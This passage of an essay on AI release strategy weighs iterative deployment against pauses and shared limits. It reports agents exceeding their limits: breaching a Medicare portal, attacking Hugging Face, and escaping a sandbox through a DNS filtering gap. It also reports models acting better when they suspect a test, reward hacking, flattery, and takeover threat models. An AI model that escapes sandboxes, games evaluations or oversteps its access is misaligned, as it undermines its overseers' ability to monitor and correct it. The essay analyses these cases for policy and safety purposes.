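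His point about consent is stronger. Someone who signs up for an experimental chatbot, knowing that it makes mistakes, has agreed to some risk. ChatGPT's first users had fair notice, because Altman introduced it as an early demo and "very much a research release". But a product with hundreds of millions of users no longer looks like an experiment, and when an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, the people who received it didn't know that anything had changed. OpenAI later promised to let volunteers try some updates first, which was a small step towards what Mizrahi had asked for.

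Some users have since sued OpenAI. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions that cost him money and his reputation. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on his behalf, accuses OpenAI of cutting safety testing short and selling the product "without a single warning to consumers". In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. Its attorney general said Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids", as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The objection is more serious for children because they can't give the informed consent that would justify testing a product on them.

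### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated the action but filed separately in their own state courts, and the complaints share long identical passages. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan suicide and violence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main legal charge is that OpenAI lacked good grounds for claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

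OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes the company as saying that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. The allegations may all predate that release, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

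No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and proving that a chatbot caused a suicide will be difficult. The charge that OpenAI misled people doesn't depend on that proof in the same way. OpenAI defends early release on the grounds that laboratory tests can't find every fault, so it would contradict itself if it told parents that testing had already made ChatGPT safe. It could consistently say that it had tested ChatGPT carefully and expected to find more problems. The courts will now examine its exact words to decide whether it claimed more than that.

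The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Mizrahi proposed, and require the proof before release. A consumer-protection court may be reluctant to order anything so broad.

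The lawsuits also give some idea of how quickly the law adjusts. Almost four years passed between ChatGPT's launch and these complaints, and OpenAI had replaced its models many times by then. Such cases can still change products, though sometimes only after many years. In August 2026, when Instagram was almost sixteen years old, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state.

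The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, concerns experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI had not released those models, so neither Hugging Face nor anyone else could decide whether to accept the risk.

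## When learning from release fails

Learning from release is a kind of trial and error. It works when the developer can see that something has failed, can repair the damage, learns lessons that apply to the next system, and finishes the correction before the next advance arrives. A cook who oversalts a soup meets all four conditions. She can taste the mistake, nobody is hurt, tomorrow's soup will be much like today's, and she has until then to change the recipe.

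The sedative thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957, met only some of the conditions for learning from release. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before doctors traced the cause in 1961. The harm appeared months after the mothers took the drug, and nobody could undo it. But governments applied the lesson to other drugs by demanding much stronger evidence of safety before a company could sell a new medicine.

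### How each condition can break

A developer may fail to see a problem because the user doesn't know that an answer has harmed her, because the harm takes years to appear, or because a model behaves better in tests than in use. Even a developer that finds the problem can't always repair the damage. It can't recall published weights, make stolen medical records private again or bring back someone who has died.

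Lessons from one release don't carry over when the next system is of a different kind. A developer that has taught a chatbot to be careful about medicines has learned little about how an agent will behave when it controls a company's network.

Correction can also be too slow. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months but takes four months to find and fix a typical fault. By the time the fix is ready, two newer models are in use, and both may have the same fault. Releasing less often would leave more time for fixes, but each model would then differ more from the last, and old lessons would be less likely to apply. If AI advances quickly enough, no release schedule can both leave enough time for fixes and keep the steps small enough for old lessons to apply.

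### Problems that stay hidden

John Wentworth, who researches alignment (getting AI to act reliably as people intend), thinks learning from release will probably fail because people won't see what goes wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), he imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the manager's dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop their software from reporting the rest. The dashboard shows fewer errors, while customers have as much trouble as before, and eventually more.

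In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Wentworth argues that this also removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like grasping to the human raters. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a milder case, in which users' ratings helped produce flattery that many of them liked.

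People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. It works perfectly, the plans spread, and somebody later realises that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI could have told people this if they had asked. Testing the generator more often wouldn't have revealed the danger, because it always worked as intended.

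His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people for decades. He thinks no laboratory test could have revealed this, because it would have had to run for decades on a very large scale. But public-health experts, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned of the danger in 1925. They couldn't yet prove it, and the companies kept selling the petrol. So the failure was partly in seeing the problem and partly in deciding who had to prove what.

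Wentworth gives most weight to an argument from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not whether Bob *should* vote for her, which depends on what kind of society he wants. A developer that improves its models by trial and error will get better at raising whatever it measures, such as users' satisfaction, and the measure may gradually diverge from what people originally wanted.

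A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing, when it works by degrees. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and fixing some may be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so safety researchers should work on the hidden ones. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it isn't evidence that the hidden problems will be fatal. Wentworth does put the probability that relying on the loop to align AGI will fail close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth quotes in support, is far less pessimistic.

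### The system that allows no second try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that repair will eventually become impossible. Nobody chooses exactly what a trained system will end up pursuing. This is tolerable while systems are weak, because people can switch them off and retrain them. A system able to overpower people could prevent that, and would have a reason to if its aims conflicted with theirs. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, so the first real test of their methods will be on a system they can no longer correct, and the book argues that everyone will die if the methods fail then.

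Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. In 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to help its ageing batteries. A small mistake in the update overwrote the data the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth, and engineers couldn't send a correction because they never regained contact.

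Defenders of gradual release reply that smaller failures will come first, because a system that could overpower everyone will probably have predecessors that could do limited damage, and some of those will misbehave and be caught. They add that developers can learn beforehand even if the first critical attempt has to succeed, just as a surgeon spends years assisting at operations before her first solo one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable enough system has reason to behave well until it is sure it can overpower people, so the failures people see would come from systems too weak or too careless to wait.

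Safety methods also improve with use. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still succeeded against every system they tried. The result also measures protection against people who misuse a model, so it may be weak evidence about a model that itself works against its developer. Altman argues more generally in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026), a September interview, that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, "but we also have better tools to help us with it".

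Waiting also has drawbacks. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if advanced AI would lead to a cure, each year of delay would mean that many deaths. A cautious developer may also lose its place to a careless one. But even a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, or nearly 70 years of malaria. Delay would prevent those expected deaths only if people used the time to reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that would take far more than a few extra months of testing.

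Both sides can accept that some failures would be beyond repair, and that today's models teach researchers something. Which side is right depends on whether the failures of weaker systems resemble those of the first system that people can't correct. If they do, developers can prepare for the dangerous failure by learning from small ones, and gradual release is a good way to do that. If they don't, a developer can spend years getting better at fixing small failures without learning how to prevent the dangerous one.

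This is the continuity premise applied to the most dangerous step, and nobody can test it directly before taking that step. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, considers whether a developer could start with a moderately powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that fully does. It describes the possibility as worth studying, but still describes an attempt at superintelligence on that basis as reckless and likely to fail.

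### Forty releases

The total risk from a series of releases depends heavily on how much developers learn along the way. If each release carries a 0.5% chance of irreparable harm, the chance of such harm over 40 releases is about 18% (1 − 0.995^40). If lessons from earlier releases halve the risk per release after every ten releases, the total falls to about 9%. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate how small risks add up.

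| Risk per release | Chance of irreparable harm over 40 releases |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 18% |
| Halves after every ten releases | 9% |
| Doubles after every ten releases | 53% |

If the risk keeps halving, the total stays below 10% however many releases follow, whereas a constant risk eventually makes disaster almost certain. But more than half of the 9% comes from the first ten releases, before the developer has learned much. The last row covers models that become more dangerous faster than safety methods improve. If lessons halve the risk while growing abilities double it, the risk stays constant and the total is again 18%.

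We can't tell from a clean record which row is right. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 40 safe releases would show only that the risk per release was probably under 7.5%, fifteen times the figure in the example. Altman may be right that "It has all gone quite well so far", as he told Allen, but there have been far too few major releases to rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the record is even weaker evidence, because they expect the risk to be concentrated in one future system, which the earlier releases don't test.

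### Models that suspect a test

Developers learn most from a safety test if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. That December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

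That doesn't prove the model can recognise a test. If Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test just as often in ordinary work, its suspicion would give it no basis for acting differently when testers were watching.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports results from AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A researcher who relied on what the models wrote would therefore have seen fewer signs of awareness in Opus 4.6, even though it recognised evaluations more often.

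Developers also need to know whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does. Anthropic has tried to find out by examining its models' internal activity as well as their text. For Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as ones in which this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company didn't report how far the choices moved or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the published results overstate or understate the models' safety.

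*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's public model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an extra line said the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold.

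OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

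The line that peralice added mentions agent behaviour, so it also reveals the purpose of the test, which may explain why these findings seem contradictory. A model that knows its conduct is being tested may behave better, while one that thinks its technical skill is being tested may ignore a warning in order to finish the task. If so, developers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is slightly worse than it looks. They would have to learn what the model thinks each test is measuring. OpenAI has started to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, which it can do only because it sees both. This supports release, or at least some real use outside the laboratory.

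Models in use are also getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let an overseer catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening across the models that AISI tested before release, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It had introduced a new system for disclosing them in September, when it released six reports (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). One of the 19 cases was from June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information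 Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

It is hard to infer a failure rate from the nineteen published cases. OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks, so the rate could be tiny, but the cases include only what the company noticed and chose to report. A developer that looks harder for failures and discloses more of them will also seem worse than one that does neither.

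*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four cases it published in October as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If a serious fault takes months to discover, the developer may already be selling the next model and training the one after that. On this evidence, timely correction looks the weakest of the four conditions.

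Outside testers have also had failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran in July, in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting people outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that it has since improved its security and monitoring.

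Nine in 43 is about one run in five, so a tester who ran the exercise ten times would have had a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Faults that common are easy to find if testers run the right exercise and read the results. The damage stayed limited, and AISI and Anthropic published investigations that other developers can use. This is roughly what defenders of gradual release mean when they predict that smaller failures will come first.

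It is also what one would expect for a while if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, because they never claimed that weak systems would behave perfectly. The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their limits and that people can still repair most of the damage, but they can't show that the same will be true of a much stronger system.

### The acceleration as a test of continuity

OpenAI's assumption that AI would advance in small steps became somewhat harder to defend in 2026. Since February, OpenAI's pretraining error has fallen about seven times as fast as before. To keep the steps equally small on that measure, a developer that used to release a model every six months would now have to release one every 26 days, which is too little time for almost any serious study of a model's effects.

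Broader measures of ability show no matching break, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has only about doubled. That is a serious change, but not the overnight leap people usually mean when they worry about continuity. A developer could keep up by doubling its effort on safety or halving the time between releases. Individual skills changed far more abruptly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did between spring and September.

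For safety, changes in behaviour matter more than test scores, and behaviour can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. OpenAI's long-running model from July kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped its predecessors. A sentence that had almost no effect on Fable 5.1 had a strong effect on Fable 5.2, the next version of the same model. Anyone who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such a sentence doesn't matter would have been wrong by the next release.

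Some lessons did survive. OpenAI began monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions because of its long-running model, and this practice should remain useful with later models. General methods seem to carry over better than specific findings about how a model behaves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) wrote that most current models seemed to him "pretty well aligned" and that he remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent only if good behaviour in current models is limited evidence that future models will behave well.

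Altman's position has moved a little in this direction. He told Allen that developers were "just sailing in unknown waters" and that he expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on. Earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI had emphasised how much each system would teach it about the next.

### The models the public doesn't meet

Much of this learning now happens before any public release, while developers use their strongest models for their own work. They have good reason to, since a model can be useful to its makers before it is safe, cheap or polished enough to sell. The public therefore gets models later, and they are weaker than the ones developers are using. In November 2026, OpenAI's best unreleased model predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company launched that month. Two months earlier, just before the first Astra came out, Altman had promised "much, much, much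 more capable models coming soon".

If a developer releases AI after a fixed delay, the public falls further behind when progress speeds up. If AI gains 12 units of ability a year, a six-month delay leaves the public 6 units behind. If the pace doubles to 24 units a year, the same delay leaves the public 12 units behind. Schools, employers and lawmakers are then preparing for systems twice as far behind the frontier, even though the developer is no more secretive than before.

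Internal use can be a sensible first stage of release. The users are a small number of staff who know the model is experimental, and the developer can record everything. OpenAI caught the faults of its long-running model this way. But the developer alone decides what counts as a failure, how serious it was and whether to tell anyone else. A model working on its developer's own code and experiments can also affect every later model, so a hidden fault could do more damage there than in a customer's work.

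In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worry that a company could automate its own research and lose control of the process without outsiders noticing, or use AI that nobody else has to gain enormous power. They want developers' safety policies to cover internal use explicitly, with limits on who may use a model and for what, and some disclosure to governments.

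monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that the main check on agents inside these companies is now other AI, often built from the developer's own internal models. If the monitor and the agent come from the same family, they may share a blind spot. Their remedy is to put independent evaluators inside the developer, with enough access to test its safety claims. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

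Independent testers' access has also shrunk in at least one case. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for any of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the break was short. But a developer that controls testers' access can withhold it, and the public usually learns of this afterwards.

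Most AI rules were written with products in mind. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far this covers a company that uses its own unreleased model every day. California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which required the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They also had to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments, which they write themselves.

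Dario Amodei proposed stricter US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including evaluators inside the laboratories and a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. These rules would regulate what a company does with a model before it sells anything, which consumer law hardly covers.

Lawmakers who want such rules have little settled science to base them on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced systems, and that some of the developers' new safety practices fit poorly with methods that other dangerous industries have used for decades. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for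 conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Internal deployment makes the dilemma worse, because the companies that the rules would restrain hold the best evidence about the strongest models.

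## Restricted access, delay and shared limits

OpenAI's commitment to gradual release was conditional. In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it named were empowering malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It didn't explain how it would measure the balance or who would decide that it had shifted.

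### Whether the balance has shifted

OpenAI has not announced that the balance has shifted. In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that iterative deployment was one of the most important things the company had worked out. But he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would mean giving people less freedom to use AI so that society could better withstand its dangers.

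For hacking, such a period began within months. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed the model down (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The version it sold in September refused advanced cybersecurity tasks. That month Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, an argument backed by evidence that people can control and monitor the system. This rule reverses the 2023 plan, under which OpenAI would release models unless it had a reason to stop. OpenAI still judges its own safety case.

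The 2023 condition was about deployment, but OpenAI's most drastic steps in 2026 were about training. When it paused work on its newest models in September, ChatGPT and the programming interface kept running as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (roughly, "OpenAI again pauses training of frontier models"; Beijing Business Today, 2026). This was nearly the reverse of what the plan described. Pausing research rather than deployment was sensible, because OpenAI had never released the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

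The balance has shifted for a few dangerous abilities, and OpenAI has changed its plans for those. It has carried on with everything else, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after the first Astra. The 2023 plan also mentioned more ambitious ideas, including independent review before a training run starts, an agreement to limit the growth of computing power, and a joint slowdown at critical moments. Versions of all three came up again in 2026.

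### Building in private

A developer could also release nothing until it has a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to do this. The company announced that safe superintelligence was its one goal and one product, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that it would do nothing else until it had built one. Investors would pay for the research, so the company would not be under pressure from customers or launch dates. The founders planned to advance the technology as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead of it.

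Under this plan the developer learns only from its own tests and alone decides when the system is ready. During development, the public is exposed only if a model escapes or somebody steals it. On the day of release everyone is exposed at once, which OpenAI adopted gradual release to avoid. Secrecy has one advantage, because a company without products can't provoke its competitors into rushing out theirs, though it can still attract money to the field. By April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion.

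Sutskever softened the plan in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He still liked being free of market competition, but said the company might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because he now saw great value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He thinks such AI is very hard to imagine, and that reading an essay about it is nothing like watching it work. Even if the company went straight for superintelligence, he added, it would release the result gradually, so the open question was what to release first.

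Sutskever had built a company on the opposite plan, so this is a large concession. It supports Altman's argument about giving society time more than his argument about finding faults, because Sutskever mostly wanted people to see what was coming. He also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, developers would become much more paranoid about safety and fierce competitors would start to cooperate. A year later, the first prediction looks right.

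### Different versions for different users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, as the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

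There are two versions because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it, and a developer can't train away only the criminal use. But it can treat users differently. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous, and a developer can loosen it for approved customers. Anthropic depends on these classifiers so heavily that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until the classifiers improve, which delayed some launches (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

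OpenAI did something similar with Astra by limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It explained why in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026). The company believes there is now a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can have advanced AI before attackers can easily get the equivalent. The window closes when another developer sells the same abilities with weaker safeguards or publishes open weights.

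Restricted access keeps much of the feedback loop. The developer learns from the public how the ordinary version behaves, and from professionals how the full version does. It learns less about what the general public would do with the full version, but most people would accept that gap for hacking tools. The risk falls mainly on third parties, who could be harmed if an approved organisation is careless with its account or if someone gets around the public version's safeguards, as British government testers have done with every system they have tried.

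The company decides who counts as a defender. A large bank with a security department will probably get access, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not know that she can apply. Restricting only hacking would be a small exception to wide access. But as models improve, more of their abilities will be dangerous if misused, and the restricted version could become the one that matters most. Each new restriction moves OpenAI a little further from what Altman says he wants. He wrote in April that a handful of companies could end up holding power over superintelligence, and that he would much prefer people to hold it in a decentralised way.

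### Thirty days for the government

A June 2026 US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company should not need official permission to launch. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which are rules about what Americans may supply to foreigners. It let the models return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just taken a competitor's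 products off the market.

Giving government testers early access to a model has advantages. They may know things that a company doesn't, such as classified details of weapons or weak points in the government's own networks. They earn nothing from the launch, and nobody outside the test is exposed to the model while they work. Thirty days is long enough to run many exercises but too short to find faults that take months to appear.

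But the public learns almost nothing from the process. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests a model has to pass, or whether officials treat all companies alike. Governments also have their own interests. An intelligence agency, for example, might want to keep a hacking tool that it advises a company not to sell. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment and support independent assessments. This would address part of the problem if the institutions published their results.

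The framework also applies only when a company wants to release something. The models that attacked Hugging Face a month after the order were in an internal test, so a check before release would not have prevented the attack.

### Pausing and waiting

OpenAI has twice stopped training its newest models. The first pause lasted two weeks, according to a Fortune headline, and followed the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work to secure its research environments, extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning and advance its alignment research.

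The second pause came in September. Beijing Business Today reports that on September 20, an agent working on an information-search task inside a sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

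OpenAI closed the gap at two points. It also abandoned the training run, whose reward system had already been penalising such escapes, and decided to start a new one with more alignment measures. On 25 September it announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

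The value of a pause depends on what people do with the time. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expects to pause again. It did not name a test that the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders could not check whether it restarted too early. Still, the company found this escape in minutes, whereas some earlier ones had taken months to discover. It also gave up time in a close race, "at a real competitive cost" in its own words, while its paying customers noticed no difference.

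Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then. Constantin quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but it is hard to say how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were. Not every developer was slowing down. One day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

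Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each new model is immediately used to develop the next. He described the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He has also suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

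The table shows how many new models a developer could build in a year under such a rule, if each takes a fixed number of days to build and the developer can't begin until the wait for the previous model is over.

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

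At 120 days per model, the 14-day wait slows the developer by only about a tenth. If AI could build its own successor in a week, the same wait would slow development by two thirds. However fast the work became, the developer could never build more than 26 models a year, or about four with a 90-day wait. So Anthropic's rule has little effect when development is slow but would matter a great deal if it became very fast. The table exaggerates the effect somewhat, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

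Two weeks is also very little time to find faults in a new model, and some could easily take longer to appear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below the offer price. A less cynical explanation is that a company that waits loses ground only if its competitors don't wait too. Both explanations may be true, and either way Anthropic alone decides whether to keep the rule.

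### Limits for every developer

The main argument for shared limits is that a developer that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already suggested that the leading laboratories agree on safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Altman and Brockman later published their own proposal on the day of Amodei's announcement.

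OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, that these limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each threshold of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman warn that even a system that follows human intentions could become too advanced for people to understand or control. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

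That is a considerable change since January 2025, when Altman announced that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence and mentioned no limit. The proposal also goes further than the older policy of iterative deployment, which let a developer build whatever it liked as long as it was careful about releasing it, because developers would sometimes have to stop building.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, along with other evaluations to tell when a model is nearing a threshold. It calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". A developer can calculate it early, before the model becomes a product. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, found that people predicted the next token worse than even quite small models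 of the time. By that standard AI overtook us years ago, so perplexity can rank models but can't show how far they are above people. A developer could also stay within a perplexity limit while improving its models through reinforcement learning, because perplexity doesn't capture those improvements.

The proposal contains no numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that broke it. There may be little time to settle these questions. If developers set the limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, where OpenAI's chief scientist expects the next transformative abilities to begin, the company's best unreleased model (0.732 in November) would be about two and a half months from the limit at the pace of improvement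 since February.

The post does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a good choice because people can't correct faults they can't see. It may also be uncomfortable for OpenAI. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist had already said in September that laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable. Models are getting harder to monitor, so developers who took this test seriously might have to stop quite soon.

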